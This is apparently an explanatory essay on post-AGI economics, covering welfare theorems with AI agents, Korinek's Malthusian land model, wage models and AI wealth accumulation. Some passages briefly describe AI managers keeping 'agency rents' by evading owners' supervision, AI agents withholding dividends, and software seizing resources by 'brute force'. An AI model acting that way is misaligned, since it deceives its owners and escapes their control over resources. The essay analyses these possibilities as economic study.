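In their usual form, both theorems also assume that the people who make choices are the ones whose welfare counts, and that everything else is equipment. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks what happens to the first theorem once AI systems make choices too (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can).

Perrier sorts AI systems into four categories. Tools and delegates have no welfare that counts, and technology determines what a tool uses. The welfare of the other two categories counts in its own right. An "agent" qualifies because it directs its own economic decisions, and a "welfare subject" qualifies because it may be conscious or able to feel. Human welfare always counts. An AI system's welfare does not count merely because the system trades well, and Perrier does not claim that any current system is conscious.

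An allocation is then "autonomy-Pareto efficient" if no feasible change would help someone who counts without hurting someone else who counts. This comparison holds the list of who counts fixed, along with the surrounding institutions. Perrier proves that a competitive equilibrium is efficient in this sense under seven conditions, which are roughly as follows:

- There is a settled list, or a settled procedure for deciding, who counts before trading starts.
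- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- Delegates choose what their principals would want, or face a charge that makes them do so.
- Nobody can manipulate what others believe or want without paying for it or being subject to rules.
- Buyers can verify what they are getting and who is liable for it.
- Everyone takes prices as given, those who count buy what is best for them, and tools use fixed resources.
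- Those who count always want a little more of something that has a price, and small changes in what they have never cause a jump in their welfare.

The proof is the same as the one about Ann, with rights added to the goods she can buy. If every AI system is a tool and nothing else has changed, the result is the ordinary first theorem.

Real markets already break some of these conditions. The German petrol stations whose software may have kept prices high were not taking prices as given. Shopping agents will not match their owners' wishes exactly either, but Perrier shows that the resulting loss is limited. If an agent misjudges the value of every affordable purchase by at most 5, its choice leaves the owner at most 10 worse off than the best purchase would. The loss is greatest when the agent overrates a bad option by 5 and underrates the best one by 5.

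An AI that owns assets doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It isn't a delegate, because it has no principal, and it isn't a tool, because its purchases change with prices. Perrier would let a modeller either treat it as part of production or count its welfare. That choice can change whether the same market counts as efficient.

Suppose that AI agents own the data centres in the food example and keep the earnings. Moving 15 of their plots to food, and giving the extra rations to the workers, would save 300 lives and cost the agents 22,500 a year. The original outcome is efficient if the agents' welfare counts, because the change would hurt them, but inefficient if only people count and no person shares the agents' loss. In both cases, the workers starve unless someone moves the plots.

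Poor people also starve if humans own all the land and every AI system is a tool. That outcome is efficient too, because feeding the poor would leave the landowners worse off. Counting AI agents in the Pareto test therefore gives them the same protection the landowners already had, since no change that leaves an agent worse off can be a Pareto improvement. A transfer from rich agents to poor people would always fail that test. Coles and Hammond reached the same conclusion about rich and poor farmers, and argued that the Pareto test must be supplemented by a value judgement about distribution, or at least about extreme poverty.

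## Competition between people and machines for land and energy

The food example covered a single year and took the agents' demand for computing as given. In the longer run, agents that earn more than they need can pay for more machines, which need more land and power. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this process and asks how many people and how many machines a fixed amount of land eventually supports.

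### People and machines in the same equations

Korinek models both people and machines as entities that take in resources and supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." Machines use resources for power, repairs and building more machines.

Each group grows when its members take in more than subsistence, shrinks when they take in less, and otherwise stays the same size. Thomas Malthus published this theory about human populations in 1798. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) uses one version of the rule for people, in which a population with enough to live on grows at its normal rate. If people get only 90% of subsistence, the next period's population is 90% of what it would otherwise have been.

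In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek attributes rich countries' escape from subsistence wages to a change in what was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to live on. Afterwards, capital and technology grew faster than the population, so labour became the bottleneck and output in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Machines that can do all human work would end the shortage of labour, and land could become the bottleneck again.

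The 2018 model starts from that point. In its simplest version, output is

Y = Tᵃ (Aₕ Lₕ + Aₘ Lₘ)¹⁻ᵃ

where T is land, or any other input in fixed supply, such as energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ measure how much work each one does. The exponent a is the fraction of output that goes to landowners as rent. Human and machine work simply add up, so there is no job that only a person can do. Doubling the total amount of work less than doubles output, because the land becomes more crowded.

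Korinek then looks for steady states, in which each human consumes exactly the subsistence amount sₕ and each machine consumes exactly sₘ. The efficient steady states form what he calls a Malthusian frontier. On it, the land can support more people only if it supports fewer machines, and vice versa.

### When machines help people

If there are no machines and people own all the land, their numbers grow until output per person falls to sₕ. One more worker would then add less than this average, only (1 − a)sₕ, because everyone would have slightly less land.

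A machine does the work of Aₘ/Aₕ people, so the first one adds (1 − a)sₕ × Aₘ/Aₕ to output and uses up sₘ. It leaves something over for people if

(1 − a) Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

Aₘ/sₘ is the work a machine does per unit of upkeep, and Aₕ/sₕ is the same ratio for a person. The factor (1 − a) makes the test stricter because the machine also crowds the land. If half of output goes to landowners, a machine must do more than twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a person for the land to support more people. Below that threshold, each added machine reduces the number of people the land can support.

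### Who owns the land

Korinek's slides sketch the frontier without numbers. To illustrate it with invented figures, let a = 1/2, T = Aₕ = sₕ = sₘ = 1, and Aₘ = 4. A machine then does four times the work of a person for the same upkeep, which passes the test (2 > 1). One unit of people is the number the land supports without machines.

If people own all the land, building machines is profitable until each one earns exactly its upkeep, which happens when output reaches 2. There are then 0.67 units of machines, which use 0.67 of output. People receive the other 1.33, with 1 in rent and 0.33 in wages, so the land supports 1.33 units of people.

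Korinek points out that this case could describe machines that people own or machines that are "emancipated but broke", meaning they own themselves and nothing else. Either way, the machines earn only enough to cover their upkeep, so people would lose no income by freeing them. This supports Hanson's claim that self-ownership would not change his results, but only while people keep the land.

Now suppose that machines own half the land. Each group gets its own wages and half of the rent, and spends all of this income on upkeep and growth. The steady state has 0.93 units of people and 2.18 of machines. The table shows this case and several others, with the wage as a fraction of what a person needs to live.

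| Land owned by people | People | Machines | Output | Human share | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no machines | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 |
| All | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 58% | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 30% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 6% | 0.13 |
| None | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% | 0.13 |

In the last row, the wage is one eighth of subsistence, so no one can live on it and no people are left. The machines produce 4 units of output and use all of it. Korinek uses this case to argue that an economy doesn't need people to buy its goods, because the buyers could all be machines. He repeats the point in a later talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

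Once there are machines, output rises as people lose land, and it doubles between the second row and the last.

When people give up the first tenth of the land, the number of people the land supports falls by less than 2%, because the extra machines push up the rent on the land people still own. If people lose half of the land, the number falls by 31%.

In the half-and-half case, a machine earns only 0.64 of its upkeep from work, and the rent that machines receive covers the rest. An investor who wanted only profit would have stopped building machines long before that point. The model assumes that machines turn spare income into more machines, as Malthus assumed that families turn it into more children. Real AI agents might spend it on something else, but that would not necessarily be better for people, because the extra machines raise the rent that human landowners receive. If the agents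 in this example built only the machines that paid for themselves, and spent the rest of their income on things that did not raise the rent, the land would support just 0.67 units of people.

The assumption about people is harder to defend, because families in rich countries have not responded to higher incomes by having more children. The column for people is better read as total human consumption, measured in subsistence rations. If the human population stayed at 1 unit, average consumption per person would be 1.25 times subsistence if people owned all the land, and about 0.94 times subsistence if they owned half.

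Those are averages, and the model treats all people as one group. Even in the best case for humans, when people own every plot, the wage is only a quarter of what a person needs, so someone without land would starve unless the landowners or the state supported them.

### Korinek's long-run proposition

Machines are likely to keep improving, so Korinek lets Aₘ grow without limit. He also returns to a more general version of the model, with many goods and no particular production formula. His proposition is that human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of three things is true:

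- People stay at the point on the frontier that supports the most of them, which Korinek equates with AI agents having no property rights.
- AI agents have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the things people consume.
- Human work is essential for making something that AI agents cannot do without.

The second exception would apply if, for example, machines ran only where nobody could live or farm, on energy that nobody else could use. The third would apply if every data centre needed parts that only people could make.

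The slides contain no proof of the proposition. Korinek's list of selected papers, which runs to 2025, includes later work on AGI and wages but no full paper on this model. The example above is therefore a useful check, but it supports only part of the proposition.

If people keep half the land while machines improve, none of the three exceptions applies, because the machines own property, compete with people for the same land, and do not need human work.

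| Work done by a machine (Aₘ) | People | Human share | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 30% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.66 | 27% | 0.08 |
| 16 | 3.15 | 26% | 0.04 |

The wage tends towards zero, but the human population grows because people collect half of the land rent, which rises with output. Their share of output falls only to 25%, because landowners receive half of output and people receive half of that.

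Better machines cannot drive these people out, because the people could always farm their half of the land by themselves, which would support 0.5 units of people however good the machines became. They trade with the machines because trade supports more people. The same argument works with many goods, as long as people keep some of every fixed factor they need and nobody stops them from using it.

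For the human population to tend to zero, people's share of the land must also shrink. Korinek may have meant this, since his frontier is about who owns the land, but he does not state it in the proposition. His first exception is also stronger than necessary. People do not have to own everything, and AI agents do not have to be barred from owning property.

The faster machines improve, the faster people can lose land without ending up worse off. When a machine does the work of 4 people, people need 56% of the land to be as numerous as they were without machines. They need 27% when it does the work of 8, 13% at 16, and 2% at 100. The share they need roughly halves each time machine productivity doubles, so people end up worse off only if their actual share falls faster than that.

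The first exception also does not raise wages. Even if people own all the land, the wage in this example is 1/Aₘ, which falls to a sixteenth of subsistence when a machine does the work of 16 people. Land ownership protects the people who have it, but those who have only their work to sell are no better off.

### How land could pass to machines

The most ordinary way for land to pass from people to agents is a sale. An agent will offer more for a plot if it can earn more from it than any human manager could. The owner can instead lease the plot to the agent and collect most of the extra earnings as rent, but a lease does not help someone who needs a large sum immediately. The woman with the house and shares had 20,000 in cash and bills of 30,000. If she sells part of her land every year to cover the difference, she collects less rent the next year and has to sell more.

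Selling land at a fair price does no harm by itself if the seller invests the money in something that earns as much. In Korinek's simplest model no such investment exists, because machines earn only enough to cover their upkeep and only land yields a surplus. A real economy has other assets, although patient agents may accumulate them faster than people do.

Machines can also collect rent without owning land. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines might earn "agency rents", which is income a manager keeps because the owner cannot supervise the manager properly. If AI managers keep a tenth of the rent on human land and spend it on more machines, the result is the same as in the 90% row of the table, even though people still legally own all the land. This could happen, for example, if the AI manager of an A-corp avoids paying dividends.

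Korinek sees an early version of this in large technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. The comparison is loose because a shareholder can sell her shares, at a price that normally reflects at least part of what the company has retained. The company's wealth is therefore still part of human wealth, even when she has no say over it.

Korinek also lists ways to get resources outside the market, including "brute force", and gives computer viruses as an example of software that takes resources without paying. A virus that mines cryptocurrency uses someone else's processor and electricity. It takes only a small amount, because the owner can wipe the machine and call the police.

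The model does not estimate how likely any of these routes is. Its results follow from an assumed division of land, so someone who believes that people will keep their land can accept every equation and still expect a good outcome.

### Whether land and energy are really fixed

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek separates inputs that people or machines can make more of from those they cannot. An Nvidia Blackwell GB200 chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, but he expects the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years, and robots are similar. Land, energy and raw materials are in more limited supply, so housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages.

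The supply of electricity can grow more easily than the supply of land, because anyone with enough capital can build a power station. The sites, fuel and sunlight needed to generate it are harder to expand. A company can also often build a data centre faster than a utility can build the power stations and lines to supply it. Until the new supply arrives, households and data centres in the region compete for the existing electricity. A shortage of a few years can do serious harm, since a household can fall behind on its bills in a month.

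Korinek acknowledges that high prices encourage people to find substitutes. Expensive land, for example, led to skyscrapers. Nuclear fusion might provide much more energy, and machines might eventually settle beyond Earth. He thinks matter and energy may be the last inputs to remain scarce, and it could take a very long time to reach that limit.

Expansion could leave people slightly better off even if machines keep all the new land. Suppose again that machines do the work of 4 people and that people own half a unit of land. If machines open up nine more units elsewhere and keep them all, people own 5% of the land, and their share of output falls from 30% to 3%. But the land supports 1.12 units of people instead of 0.93, because there are more machines for each unit of land and people's plots earn more rent. This assumes that machines and goods move freely between the old land and the new.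 If the new land were on Mars, it would probably do little for rents on Earth, and people would be about where they started.

Growth also uses up new room quickly. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people currently use, though nobody could capture all of it because much of it falls on oceans, forests and farms. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 460 years to reach that level. If it doubled every 18 months, like output in Hanson's machine economy, it would take about 20 years. This limit is too distant to matter for policy at today's growth rates, but people already alive would see it reached at the rates predicted by some economic models of AI.

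### Why small needs are not enough

Another reply is that people need very little compared with what the Earth could supply. A vast economy could provide their food, shelter and power with a tiny fraction of its output.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) explains why a tiny fraction might not be enough. If other uses of the same resources push up the price of food, as computing did in the example of the 100 plots, an income that is a tiny share of the whole economy buys very little. The paper gives biofuels as a precedent, citing work on their role in recent famines. When fuel companies buy maize to make fuel, motorists compete for it with people who eat it. The case shows how such competition works, but it doesn't show what machines would do, because the motorists were human and some governments required the fuel companies to buy the crops.

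Solar power could create the same competition for farmland. Panels turn perhaps a fifth of sunlight into electricity, while a crop typically stores around 1% or less as food, so a field can supply much more energy to machines than to people. Farms survive next to solar panels today because demand for electricity is limited at prices that cover the cost of the panels. That limit would disappear if agents could always profit from using more power.

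The economy as a whole shows little sign of this competition yet. Data centres take up far less land than farms and use only a small part of the world's electricity, although they can strain the grid where many are clustered. Korinek's evidence is suggestive at best. He mentions that Silicon Valley land and programmers, both of which AI development uses heavily, have become more expensive. But well-paid people also bid up house prices in Silicon Valley, and programmers may not stay scarce because AI systems can learn to program.

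He also divides American spending in 2018 into "human absorption" (consumption, at 68% of GDP) and "machine absorption" (investment, at 18%), with government spending shared between the two. He thinks the machine figure is far too low, because firms count most of what AI uses as running costs. But investment also includes new houses, which are for people, and in that respect the figure is too high. Neither figure isolates AI, and nearly all the machines belonged to people, who collected the income.

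Because human needs are small, protecting people does cost less. Korinek argues that a "small sliver" of the growing output could compensate workers whose wages fall. In the example with machines that do the work of 100 people, the rent from 2% of the land would keep as many people alive as lived there before machines existed. This would barely affect the agents, but they would still pay full price for that 2% if its owners offered to sell.

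## What people could still sell: wages and comparative advantage

In Korinek's land model, people without land have only their work to sell, and the wage falls to a small fraction of what they need to live. Many economists expect wages to be higher than that. They usually start from comparative advantage, Ricardo's principle that someone who is worse at everything still has something worth selling.

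### One human and one AI

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or carry out 10 building inspections, while a human surveyor can write one report or carry out one inspection. The AI is faster at both, but in the six minutes it spends on an inspection it could have written 10 reports. The surveyor gives up only one report to do an inspection, so her comparative advantage is in inspections.

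If both work ten hours a day, trade lets them produce more in the same time:

| | Reports, working apart | Inspections, working apart | Reports, trading | Inspections, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 600 | 40 | 650 | 35 |
| Surveyor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 605 | 45 | 650 | 45 |

Any price between 1 and 10 reports per inspection leaves both better off, and the top of that range is the most she can earn. If anyone can rent a copy of the AI for $20 an hour, an inspection by a copy costs $2, so she can charge no more than that and makes at most $20 a day. If more copies become available and the rental price falls to $2 an hour, she makes at most $2 a day, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed.

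Whether she can live on $2 depends on what else has become cheaper. Reports and inspections now cost a tenth of what they did, so she can buy as many as before. If food has also fallen to a tenth of its old price, she is no worse off. But if food still costs $10 a day, because farmers and data centre operators are bidding for the same land, she cannot live on her wage. Much of the disagreement about wages after AGI is about whether the prices of goods like food will fall as far as wages do.

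Trade might also not happen. Her inspection saves the AI six minutes, but if the AI needs seven minutes to brief her and check her work, it will do the inspection itself even if she offers to work for free. Faster machines make this more likely, because an AI that does 100 inspections an hour saves only 36 seconds by hiring her.

*What will remain for people to do* lists comparative advantage among three limits that would leave some tasks to people even if machines were better at everything. This claim is about who does which tasks and doesn't imply any minimum level of pay.

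### What it costs to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns the cap on the surveyor's pay into a general result. In his model, compute can eventually do every kind of work, though some kinds take much more of it than others, and the total amount of compute grows without limit. He includes physical work and also care, on the assumption that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

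He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If the amount stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive.

Compute eventually takes over at least part of every bottleneck. If only people produced energy, for instance, the rest of the economy would grow until another unit of energy was worth enough to justify using compute to produce it. Comparative advantage doesn't confine AI to what it does best, because when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set the prices. In the example above, the AI still does 35 of the 45 inspections.

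With one type of worker and only bottleneck work, Restrepo's long-run formula for output simplifies to

Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Another worker adds as much as c extra units of compute, so the wage is A × c. People who can do several jobs choose the one that would take the most compute to replace. An hour of the surveyor's reports saves a hundredth of an hour of the AI's time and an hour of her inspections saves a tenth, so she does inspections.

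The labour share in this formula, cH/(Q + cH), tends to zero because Q keeps growing while c and H do not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers managed about 10²¹ in 2023, and that computers might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, 8,000 times as many as the computers of 2023. Under the formula, the labour share could be close to 100% with the computers of 2023, 50% once computers match the human total, and practically nothing at 10⁵⁴. The fall would come sooner if AI needs less computing than a brain to do the same job.

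Supplementary work doesn't prevent the labour share from falling. People keep these jobs only while they cost less than the compute that could replace them, so the cost of that compute caps their pay too.

### Why Restrepo still expects workers to gain

Wages need not fall when workers' share of output shrinks. Restrepo imagines moving a representative 1% of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they would work as people did before. They would produce 1% of what the whole workforce produced before AGI. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much in the AGI economy. Since competing employers pay workers what they add, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

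Better software does not undermine this. If it halves the compute needed for every task, c halves, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so the wage buys the same amount of goods. The surveyor was in this position when her pay and the prices of reports and inspections all fell tenfold.

The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AGI economy for that land, and Restrepo accepts that the guarantee then fails. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, which protects people who own land, as in Korinek's model.

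The guarantee covers total wages, so some workers can still lose badly. A worker with a rare skill earns a premium only until a machine can do the last of her tasks. Her wage then falls gradually if a shortage of hardware has been holding automation back, but it can drop suddenly if hardware is plentiful and only the software was missing.

### Wages that rise before they fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) looks more closely at the path to full automation. It breaks work into small tasks and assumes that machines take over the simplest first. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. It treats new jobs as only new combinations of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before chatbots existed.

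Early automation raises wages, because machines multiply the output of simple tasks while workers concentrate on the rest. Later, wages fall because too many people crowd into too few tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. By Korinek and Suh's formula, they peak at nearly seven times their starting level, then fall by about 85%, back to exactly where they began, by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the remaining tasks, but there are too few of them to keep labour scarce.

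That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, so people build more machines, and workers become scarce again relative to capital. Wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. In one simulation, AI rapidly automates a large block of tasks and wages collapse, but they recover once investment catches up.

Wages can recover because machines still can't do some tasks. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever. But if there is a most complex task and machines master it, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate machines reaching that point within 20 years and within 5, and find growth about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual case. The argument for a limit is that the brain has finite computing power. Part of the argument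 against one is that societies might refuse to automate some jobs, such as those of judges and priests.

These results are compatible with Restrepo's. He compares wages at the end of the process with wages in an economy without compute, while wages in Korinek and Suh's model collapse from a peak that automation created. A worker whose pay rises from one to seven and then falls back to one has lost nothing by Restrepo's measure, but she may be unable to repay a mortgage she took out when her pay was seven.

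### When workers must gain

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, are more optimistic about wages because they assume that investors can always build more of a new technology. Suppose a workshop produces output worth 100 a year, pays 40 for its machines and pays the other 60 in wages. A new technique raises output to 120 with the same machines and workers. The machines' owners cannot charge more than 40, because a higher return would attract investors to build more machines. Wages therefore rise to 80. Workers receive the whole gain of 20 because labour is the only input that nobody can make more of.

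With many goods and many kinds of workers, the average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even if they do, at least one type of worker gains. If people can move freely between occupations, every type gains.

These results require constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), competitive markets and a constant interest rate. The disagreement with Korinek and Suh comes from the assumption about the interest rate. In their model, once machines can replace workers completely, the return on another machine stays high however many there already are, so the interest rate stays high and the owners of capital keep the gain. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that wages could fall if the interest rate rose, and that the gains could go to the owners of a scarce input, such as a rare earth needed for robots.

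Caselli and Manning compare steady states and leave out the transition between them. In the journal version of their paper, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they say only that new technology is "unlikely" to lower the wages of all workers.

### The dispute over subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a one in three chance of this happening before 2045 and a two in three chance before 2125. He starts from a simpler version of Hanson's production function,

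Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

which gives a wage of aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. Like Hanson, he counts machine workers as part of L. Suppose a and b are both one half, AI multiplies the labour supply by 100, and factories, roads and other capital grow only fourfold. The wage falls to a fifth of its old level unless technology, A, improves fivefold.

Barnett thinks technology might improve that much, because AGI could also do research. But he doubts it can improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he expects scarce land and energy to push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, as they do in Korinek's model.

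Critics reply that AI belongs in K with other equipment, and that more equipment has raised wages for two centuries. Power looms and trains also replaced workers, and later generations found jobs in new industries. They expect AI to spread unevenly and people to move into supervising it. In medicine, for example, licensing and the consequences of mistakes would slow its spread.

Whether AI is counted as labour (L) or capital (K) decides the result in advance. Output in this equation is zero without labour, so to count AI as capital is to assume that machines will always need people. The power loom did need an operator, but an AI that could run the loom, repair it and sell the cloth would not.

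We have little historical evidence about machines of that kind. The economist Philip Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for American computers and electronics, capital earns only about half of the value once you count the work that went into the parts and machines. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore good evidence about partial automation, but much weaker evidence about what Barnett describes. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs.

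The critics have a stronger case on timing, since Barnett himself gives less than even odds that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045. They also object that talk of starvation is misleading, because he expects most people to live comfortably on other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes this point much more prominently, predicting that wages will collapse while living standards rise. The woman with the house and the shares would do well in that case, but her neighbour, who owns neither, would still need someone to pay for his food.

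Leontief's comparison of workers to horses illustrates the same point about wages. A horse still had a comparative advantage after the tractor arrived, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it. The comparison is weaker where customers care who does the work. Concertgoers, for example, may want a human performer, whereas farmers did not care what pulled the plough.

### Work that stays human

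People could also stay well paid if machines never become able to do some step that everything else depends on. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and AI takes over nine of them. That person can then finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, and the remaining hour becomes very valuable. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) summarises work by Charles Jones and others, who argue that such bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI does much of the research.

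Restrepo's model has similar bottlenecks but assumes that compute can eventually remove every one. High pay for the last work done by people is a reason to automate it. In Sytsma's simulations, the economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average when AI could replace people than when it could only assist them. The figure assumes that the AI is safe, but it gives an idea of how profitable it would be to remove the last bottleneck.

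A preference for human providers is harder to automate away. Alex Imas's *What will be scarce?* uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the human is part of what the customer is buying. This sector could include far more than performers. A doctor might leave the paperwork and diagnosis to AI and still be paid for explaining the result to a frightened patient.

Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described one of his experiments to Patel. People bid real money for an art print made by either a person or an AI. When there was only one copy, they bid much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with one artist. If so, people may still be able to charge a premium for one-off work such as portraits, but less so for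 work that reaches thousands of people.

Even a mild preference could matter a great deal. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But the supply of machine goods can grow without limit, while there is only so much human time. With L fixed at 1, human services receive 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then the consumer has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

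Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Land and minerals may also stay scarce, and armies and advertisers always want more than their rivals have. Machines will also invent new things to want. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of total spending.

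Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell expects nearly everyone to prefer driverless taxis eventually, at which point a human driver could not attract passengers even by offering free rides. Watching a merely good human performer likewise takes time that the customer could spend on something better.

### Whether AI buyers would want people

All of this concerns human customers. An AI delegate that books a concert for its human owner will hire human musicians if the owner wants them, but an AI spending its own money has no obvious reason to. The law might give it a reason to hire some people, since an agent that wanted a Delaware corporation would still need a few human directors.

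An AI owner that reinvests everything is especially unlikely to spend much on human services. The consumer Trammell describes buys them only after tiring of machine goods. An agent that always wants more compute never tires of it, and Forethought's essay shows that even one person with such unlimited demand could drive the labour share to zero by accumulating enough capital.

If AI owners buy nothing from people, the market for human services depends on what people earn from property or receive in transfers. Suppose people collect 20 in dividends and rent, and spend half of their total income on one another's services and half on machine-made goods. Wages then settle at 20 and total human income at 40. People spend 20 on machine-made goods, the same amount they receive in dividends and rent. If dividends and rent fall to 10, wages also fall to 10. If they fall to zero, people can still cut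 each other's hair, but they can't pay for food from machine-owned farms.

### The claim that superintelligence may be useless

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which people and stronger AI agents never trade. The game has two powerful AI agents, two humans and a fixed total amount of money. Each player spends all its money every round, dividing it between itself and the others in proportions it fixes at the start. A dollar spent on a given seller always brings the same satisfaction, and every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. The players care only about their average satisfaction in the very long run.

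In the proof, an AI never buys from a human, because spending a dollar on itself gives it more satisfaction and lets it keep the dollar. Humans therefore never get back the money they spend on AI. A human who spends 10% of her money on AI every round has less than a tenth left after 22 rounds and eventually has nothing. Her long-run satisfaction is then zero, so she does better by never buying from the AI. The toy example in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* relied on the same loss of money.

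The first step fails in an ordinary market because the human could cut her price. The surveyor is ten times slower than the AI at inspections, but if she charges less than 10 reports per inspection, the AI saves by hiring her. In Cai and colleagues' game, satisfaction per dollar is fixed, so nobody can offer a discount. The game also treats everything a seller offers as one product, which leaves no room for comparative advantage. Cai and colleagues plan to add different products and a growing money supply in later work.

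The two-player version of the game has a similar problem. The players trade only if each gets at least twice as much satisfaction per dollar from the other as from itself. If the other player always spends everything on you, you eventually hold all the money by spending only on yourself, but hold half of it on average by spending everything on the other player. Each dollar you spend on the other player therefore has to bring twice as much satisfaction to make up the difference. But money is useful only for what it buys, and in a real economy, a player who accumulated all of a fixed stock of money would mostly push up prices.

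The second step still holds if dealing with people uses more resources than their work is worth, as it did when briefing the surveyor took seven minutes. People who sell nothing to machines, and have no property income or transfers, cannot keep buying from machines. In the game, they can still trade with each other, so they are no worse off than if the AI did not exist. They would be worse off if the machines also bid for their land.

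### Wages and jobs so far

The cost of replacing human work is falling fast where AI can already do it. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. But Patel said in his 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell that an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. An hour of computing is expensive because it can now do much more.

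The number of AI copies that could substitute for workers is still modest. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. The frontier copies would equal about 1% to 5% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, or around four times that if they ran day and night. Many jobs also involve physical work that these copies cannot do.

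National figures show no collapse in employment or in the share of income that goes to wages. Patel put that share at about 60%, and Imas called it surprising that it has stayed so high through so much automation. Some economists think it has slipped over the past 20 or 30 years, but Imas cited research that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant. He also said that the employment rate among Americans of prime working age was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000.

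Employment in the relational sector is harder to measure. According to Forethought, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Imas complained to Patel that nobody collects good data on how much extra customers would pay to have a human do the work, and that the main American database of job tasks is poor and rarely updated.

The employment rate can also stay high while workers in the most exposed jobs suffer large losses. American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with automatic switches between about 1920 and 1940, although the technology existed at the start. Most of the operators found other work, but it paid less.

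## Who ends up owning the capital

A household that cannot live on its wages has to live on what it owns or on transfers. Besides land, it might own capital, meaning shares, machines, data centres and anything else productive that someone can build more of. People own practically all capital today. If agents came to own assets, legally or through companies that no person controlled, the proportion owned by people could shrink even without theft or unfair trade.

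### The arithmetic of wealth shares

A fortune grows by what it earns minus what its owner spends. If 1,000 earns 80 in a year and the owner spends 50, it grows by 30, or 3%. Let A be the total wealth of AI agents and H the total wealth of people. For each group, let r be the yearly return and c the yearly spending, both as fractions of wealth. The ratio A/H then grows at the rate

(rₐ − cₐ) − (rₕ − cₕ)

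which is the gap between the two growth rates. Wages and pensions lower cₕ, because a household that pays some bills from them draws less from its wealth.

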